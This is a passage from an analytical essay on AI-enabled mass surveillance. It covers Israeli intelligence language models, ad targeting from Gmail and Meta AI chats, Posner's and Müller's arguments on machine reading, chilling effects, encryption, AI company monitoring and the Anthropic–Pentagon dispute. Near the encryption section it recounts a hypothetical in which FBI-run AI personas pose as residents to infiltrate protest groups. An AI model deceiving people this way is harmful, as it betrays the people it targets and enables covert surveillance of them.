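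The large model was meant to answer questions about particular people, but the smaller language models the army already used may be more important. These models transcribe calls in spoken Arabic, translate them into Hebrew and sort the results. Two sources told +972 Magazine that the army uses them to find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Commanders who don't know Arabic can read the translations and choose people to arrest. One source said sometimes a commander simply "wants 100 arrests per month in his area".

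Anger at the occupation is presumably common among people living under it, so a search for this kind of dissent should produce long lists even if the models are mediocre. The sources similarly said that the models had helped to increase arrests significantly. They also said that accuracy was not necessarily the most pressing problem, because a vague suspicion is often enough to hold someone for six months without charge. The army didn't answer the reporters' specific questions, and said only that professionals oversee its use of such tools to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

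One of the intelligence sources in effect disagreed with Klein. The source said AI lets the army work with the data of "far more people", including human rights activists and Palestinians building homes, not only people who might carry out a shooting. An agency has less reason to leave anyone out once translation and sorting are cheap.

The project also met a limit that Schneier's essay doesn't discuss. The officer in charge said that existing models could handle the formal Arabic of newspapers but not spoken dialects, and few transcripts of ordinary calls were available online. So Unit 8200 used its intercepts, and the training text came to 100 billion words, about two-thirds of what the ten million people in the earlier cost estimate say in a day. A government that already records everyone can collect enough speech to teach a model the local dialect. Without those recordings, a cheap model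 may handle the dialect poorly. Mali may have this problem too, since many Malians speak Bambara, and far less text exists in Bambara than in French or English.

OpenAI refused Unit 8200's request for direct access to its model. The Israeli army began building its own model and later bought access to OpenAI's technology through Microsoft.

### Advertisers and the inbox

Schneier made one prediction about companies that is specific enough to check. He argued on his blog, Schneier on Security, that Google had stopped using the content of Gmail to choose advertisements almost certainly because keywords gave advertisers so little information. He thought language models would soon change that.

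By the summer of 2026, Google had not resumed using Gmail data for targeted advertising, according to a spokesperson quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails*, who didn't rule it out for the future. But Google's models now process Gmail messages for another purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Can Proactively Analyze Gmail, Photos, Searches* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Google introduced Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets its AI assistant draw on a user's messages and photos.

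Suppose someone asks which car to buy, and the assistant checks their email to see what they drive now. The answer goes into their search history, and Fast Company Middle East found a Google support document saying that the company uses this history to personalize ads. Google says it doesn't currently use Personal Intelligence for targeting. Schneier's prediction has therefore not come true so far, but the technical obstacle he identified is largely gone, and the remaining obstacle is mostly a promise.

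Meta went further in October 2025, when it announced that what people type or say to its chatbot, Meta AI, would help determine their ads and recommendations from 16 December, as Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune. More than a billion people use the chatbot each month, according to Meta's figures in PPC Land's *Meta plans to use AI chat data for ad targeting starting December* (2025). They can't opt out, although conversations in WhatsApp were exempt for the time being, according to TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see*. Meta says it leaves out sensitive subjects such as religion, health and political views, as The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads* (2025) noted. The change took effect on schedule, according to the June 2026 update of a marketing agency's blog post, NuTech Digital's *Meta's AI Chats Update & Privacy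 Backlash* (2025).

Meta is using what people tell its chatbot, on a scale that no human staff could manage. But Meta is a party to these conversations and isn't eavesdropping on them. A shop assistant also remembers what customers ask for, though people may tell a chatbot things they would never tell a shop assistant. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that Meta launched its AI features in September 2023 and disclosed this use of the chats only two years later. That delay fits Schneier's expectation that companies that store conversations will eventually find a use for them.

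Amazon's change to Alexa is weaker evidence. In March 2025 the company told owners of some Echo speakers that it was removing a setting that kept recordings of their requests on the device. The recordings would now go to Amazon's servers, though owners could still choose not to have them saved there. Schneier's concern was that voice assistants would start saving the conversations around them, whereas this change applied to what people say to Alexa after the word that wakes it.

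## Whether machine reading is spying, what harm it does, and what limits it

### When only a machine reads the messages

Most of the spying described so far ended with a person reading something, such as a dossier or a translated call. In mass spying, only a model would read most of the messages, because no agency has the staff to look at everything the model reads. Some people would therefore object that if no person reads your messages, nobody has spied on you.

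The American judge Richard Posner (2005) made this argument in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, after the press revealed that the NSA had been monitoring Americans outside the usual legal process. He wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy", since a computer isn't a sentient being. He argued that the machines protected privacy, because their sifting kept most of the data away from intelligence officers. He accepted that officials might use the data that reached them to blackmail or intimidate political enemies, but thought the danger remote, because American government leaks so much that the public would soon find out. Such exposure offers some protection if voters can punish officials, but little otherwise.

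A 1982 US Defense Department manual had a similar effect. It counted information as "collected" only once an intelligence agency employee had received it for use. *When Is Intelligence Considered “Collected”?* (Aftergood, 2006) quotes the analyst John Pike, who thought the wording would allow speech recognition software to search Americans' calls for sleeper cells. A handbook published by The Intercept (2014) taught intelligence staff not to confuse this meaning with the one in the Army's dictionary, where collecting information simply means gathering it.

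James Clapper, who was director of national intelligence when Snowden's disclosures began, compared the NSA's stored data to a library in which officials open very few of the books. A language model is more like a librarian who has read all the books and will answer questions about them. Under the Defense Department's 1982 wording, a model could have summarized everyone's phone calls without "collecting" anything until an employee opened a summary. Since 2016, the department's general manual has counted information as collected when an agency receives it. *The NSA's New SIGINT Annex* (2021) describes the newer rules that apply specifically to NSA interception.

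Google once defended the advertisements in Gmail much as Posner defended the NSA, with one executive saying that worrying about a computer reading your email was like worrying about your dog seeing you naked. In *Surveillance by Algorithm* (2014), Schneier replied that a dog can't remember the details, tell anyone about them or reveal them under a court order. A computer can store what it reads and alert a person, and you can't check whether it has. In a later version, published by The World (2015), he added that the dog doesn't understand what it sees. That difference has become more important as computers have got better at interpreting text.

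Schneier also conceded that we would have no reason to worry about algorithms going through our data if a computer could be isolated as completely as a dog is.

Ben Garfinkel, who had worked on privacy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, described in a 2020 talk how software might come closer to that. A guard checking a bag for a bomb normally has to open it and see everything else inside, whereas a sniffer dog reveals only whether there is a bomb. Airport body scanners showed staff something close to a naked image of each passenger until new software replaced it with a cartoonish figure. Garfinkel hoped that AI could likewise take over work that requires employees to look through personal records.

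Garfinkel acknowledged that employees might still look at the data. He therefore put more hope in secure multiparty computation, which lets several organisations process data together without any of them reading it, provided that at least one follows the rules. The technique was far too slow and awkward for most uses at the time. He was also arguing for what AI could do under the right conditions, since he thought it had almost certainly reduced people's privacy from governments and companies so far.

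Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, tried to rebut the objection that machine reading doesn't breach privacy. He argued that either the machine understands what it reads and so breaches privacy itself, or it doesn't, in which case a person has to complete the analysis and breaches privacy by doing so.

### One message in a million

Suppose ten million people each send 50 messages a day, and a model reads every message and reports one in a million to the police. The police would receive 500 messages a day, which a small office could read.

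Posner's argument is fairly strong here, since officers never see the other 499,999,500 messages. But he credits the machine with sparing people a human search, when the Stasi could never have read that many messages and most would have gone unexamined. Garfinkel's examples are stronger because the guard would otherwise have opened the bag.

Müller's dilemma also covers fewer people than it seems to. If the model doesn't understand what it reads, the dilemma shows a loss of privacy only for the people whose messages reach an officer. Müller assumed that a person must complete the analysis, partly because experts advised against letting data mining trigger police action automatically. A government could ignore that advice and let the software block people's accounts, which would harm them whether or not the model understood their messages.

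People lose something even if the model doesn't report their messages. If it picked messages at random, an officer would have about a 1.8% chance of reading at least one of a given person's messages in a year, and about a 50% chance over 40 years. But the model wouldn't pick at random, and people can't easily keep their messages from being picked by avoiding certain words. The ACLU has argued that a more intelligent eavesdropper matters because it notices more, and subtler, things about us.

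The bigger loss comes from how easily an official can change what a model looks for. A dog trained to find explosives can't start looking for leaflets the next day, but an official can redirect a model by rewriting a sentence of its instructions. On Monday the model might report threats to blow up a bridge, and on Tuesday it might report plans for a protest there. If the agency has kept old messages, it can use the new instructions to search those too.

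The objection is right in the sense that it seems odd to say the police have spied on someone they have learned nothing about. But everyone whose messages pass through the system now depends on the restraint of whoever writes the question, and that is a good reason to oppose the system whether or not we call it spying. An agency could reduce this dependence by deleting unreported messages immediately and getting a judge's approval for each new question. Secure multiparty computation could also help, if an independent body had to take part in every search. Without such limits, the computer isn't isolated in the way Schneier's concession requires.

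### Self-censorship

People may also change what they say because they think a machine is reading it. Schneier and Jon Penney discuss this in a July 2026 Guardian essay, *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*. Drawing on Penney's book about chilling effects, they name four mechanisms that make people conform and censor themselves: surveillance, personalization, uncertainty and authority.

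Schneier and Penney imagine a system that catches people littering or jaywalking and fines them immediately. It watches everyone, addresses the offender personally and has the authority of the state. Uncertainty is clearer in the one-in-a-million example, where nobody knows what the model is looking for. They write that the effects are additive, so a system that uses more of these mechanisms will chill people more. This is plausible, but the essay includes no measurements to support it.

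Schneier and Penney's main concern is social progress. Same-sex relationships and marijuana use were once illegal and considered immoral but are now widely accepted, and they argue that this change required a counterculture willing to experiment first. If AI surveillance chills such experiments, they write, progress becomes "impossible". That seems too strong, because the counterculture of the 1960s grew up while the FBI was tapping phones and opening mail. They point out that the FBI was using paper index cards and that the new systems have no real precursors. That is a fair reply, but without precursors, history offers little direct evidence for their prediction.

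The best-known evidence for a chilling effect comes from Wikipedia. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney examined whether people read less about terrorism after June 2013, when Snowden's disclosures began. Penney used the "terrorism" keywords from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, and found 48 matching English-language articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. The articles received more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted one trend line to the monthly views before the disclosures and another to the monthly views afterwards, then measured the gap between the lines in June 2013.

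The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) reports that views dropped immediately by more than 30%. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) puts the drop at nearly 30%, and The Intercept (2016) at 20%. The Intercept's figure may be lower because comparing average views gives a different result from measuring the gap between two trend lines.

Something other than fear may have caused the drop. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, and by the summer the news was full of the NSA instead. Readers were also moving from computers to phones, and Wikipedia's combined figures for both only go back to 2015. But that move was gradual, so it explains a sudden drop poorly. Penney also ran a similar analysis to check whether the articles were merely following Wikipedia's overall traffic.

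Penney also asked 415 internet users to rate how likely each topic was to raise privacy concerns. Article views fell further for the topics they rated as most sensitive. Fear explains this better than a general loss of interest, although interest in the most sensitive topics might also depend most on the news. The study is decent evidence that some people avoided the articles, but weaker evidence of how many did.

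Penney measured what people read, not what they said to each other, and the surveillance people feared in 2013 did not involve language models. So Schneier and Penney are extending evidence about surveillance in general to AI. People who avoid an encyclopedia article because an agency might log the visit may well be careful about what they tell a friend, too. But some people may stop trying to protect their privacy. In a 2023 Pew poll that Yank-Jacobs cites, 71% of Americans were concerned about how the government used their data, while 61% doubted that anything they did would make a difference.

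The NSA had been collecting data for years before the disclosures changed what readers knew about it. A secret system therefore won't make people censor themselves until they suspect it exists. A government that wants obedience might get some by boasting about a system that barely works.

### What encryption blocks

A language model can't read a conversation that its operator can't obtain in readable form. End-to-end encryption, which Signal and WhatsApp use, scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that carries the message can't read it, and neither can an agency that taps the cable or seizes the company's servers, no matter how good its model is.

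But encryption doesn't protect public posts, and it doesn't stop phone carriers from recording who called whom. Carriers can also give a government the content of ordinary calls and text messages, which don't have end-to-end encryption. Spyware on a phone can read whatever its owner can read. And, as in the Syrian case, encryption doesn't protect a group from someone inside it.

Getting into such groups has traditionally required people, but AI might do some of that work. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that pose as residents of American cities and post for months, until protest organisers trust them enough to let them into their Signal and Telegram groups. The scenario is hypothetical, though Ball says all the technology for it already exists. But the FBI would still have to get into one group after another,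 which is much harder than copying everything that passes through a cable. Encryption therefore makes it hard to read everybody's messages, even though it can't guarantee that a particular person's messages stay private.

### Monitoring by AI companies

Most chatbots are different, because the company running the model can access what users type. Moxie Marlinspike, who built Signal, argues that AI companies' efforts to prevent misuse have turned this access into mass surveillance. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that the companies score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst of it to human reviewers (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*). He called the result "larger and more efficient than any other mass surveillance machinery in history".

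This is a commercial version of the one-in-a-million example, and it has the same problem. Most chats may never reach a reviewer, but the company decides what counts as bad and can change that definition. It may also keep chats that a government could later demand.

However, there is a serious case for monitoring, because people who misuse a model often reveal this only through their requests. The consultant in Mali asked for software engineering, and Anthropic could hardly have found out what the software was for without looking at the work.

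Marlinspike would prefer companies to monitor the models, by training narrow models that each recognise one kind of bad behaviour and using them to check the general models. This could help catch a model that deceives its users or breaks into computers, but it seems less suited to catching a customer with bad intentions whose model is doing what they asked. Marlinspike also has a commercial interest in the argument, because he runs Confer, a chatbot service whose conversations he says only the user can read. A service like that could prevent the company from reading a dissident's conversations, and equally those of people building a system to find dissidents.

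### What American law allows

Encryption leaves enough material accessible that the law still matters a great deal. In a September 2026 essay listed on Schneier's *Essays* page (2026), Cindy Cohn and Schneier describe how the US government moved from individual wiretaps to mass surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They write that law enforcement now uses mass surveillance routinely.

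The US Constitution generally requires a warrant for a search, but agencies can avoid the requirement by buying data. Brokers sell records that apps and shops have gathered, including people's locations. In Ball's scenario, federal agencies legally buy such data and use it to identify the people behind anonymous accounts. A person who once used a social media account to log in to a delivery service may have given the agencies the link they need.

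Agencies can also intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The intercepts include those foreigners' conversations with Americans, and agencies may then search the stored material for Americans' communications without a warrant.

In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), the civil liberties lawyer Faiza Patel warns that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. She argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) that using the models on foreign intelligence erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties. This could happen because a rule can regulate searches for an American by name or phone number, but a model can find Americans without such a search. For example, an analyst could ask it which people in the intercepts are planning to blockade a port,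 and the people it lists may be mostly Americans.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic tried to prevent some of these uses through its contract with the Pentagon. In a January 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI would make even broader data collection more attractive. In a passage Yank-Jacobs quotes, Amodei wrote that material once too plentiful to sort through could now be "transcribed, interpreted, and triangulated" to build a picture of each citizen.

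A few weeks later, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused to let the government use the model for domestic surveillance of US citizens or let the military use it to kill people autonomously. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which works as a form of embargo, and OpenAI took over the contract. In May, the Pentagon made deals with eight other companies.

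The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", and there is a good case for that position. Congress and the courts are responsible for limiting what the military does, and voters never chose Anthropic to do it. "Mass surveillance" is also a vague term, so an officer might plan an operation around a model and then have the supplier decide that the operation breaks the contract. If the law already forbids a use, banning it in the contract may add little except a chance for the two sides to disagree.

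But the law doesn't forbid everything that most people would call mass surveillance. The Pentagon might be able to lawfully buy records of millions of Americans' movements and have a model analyse them. A promise to obey the law is therefore weaker than a promise not to conduct mass surveillance. Much of the dispute is about whether existing law is good enough. Anthropic had the better argument on that question, although Congress is much better suited than a company to set the limits.

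Anthropic's condition covered only US citizens, so it wouldn't have protected most of the world. Müller observed that a country's laws typically don't stop it from spying on foreigners, and that two countries could avoid their own laws by exchanging information about each other's people. A condition in one company's contract also has little effect when the customer can buy from a competitor.

### British intelligence agencies

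The UK has a similar problem with secrecy and exemptions. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International on 3 November 2026, concludes that intelligence agencies appear to be using AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data. It says the tools can probably analyse sentiment, map people's relationships, predict their movements and identify targets. The researchers had to rely on leaked documents, cryptic procurement requests and public statements, so their account is partly guesswork.

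Their criticism of the rules is easier to check. They found that when the British government regulates AI, it still exempts the intelligence agencies from many of the requirements. The agencies need warrants to intercept communications, but a single bulk warrant can cover a huge number of messages. Such warrants were less of a threat to most senders when analysts had to read the messages themselves.
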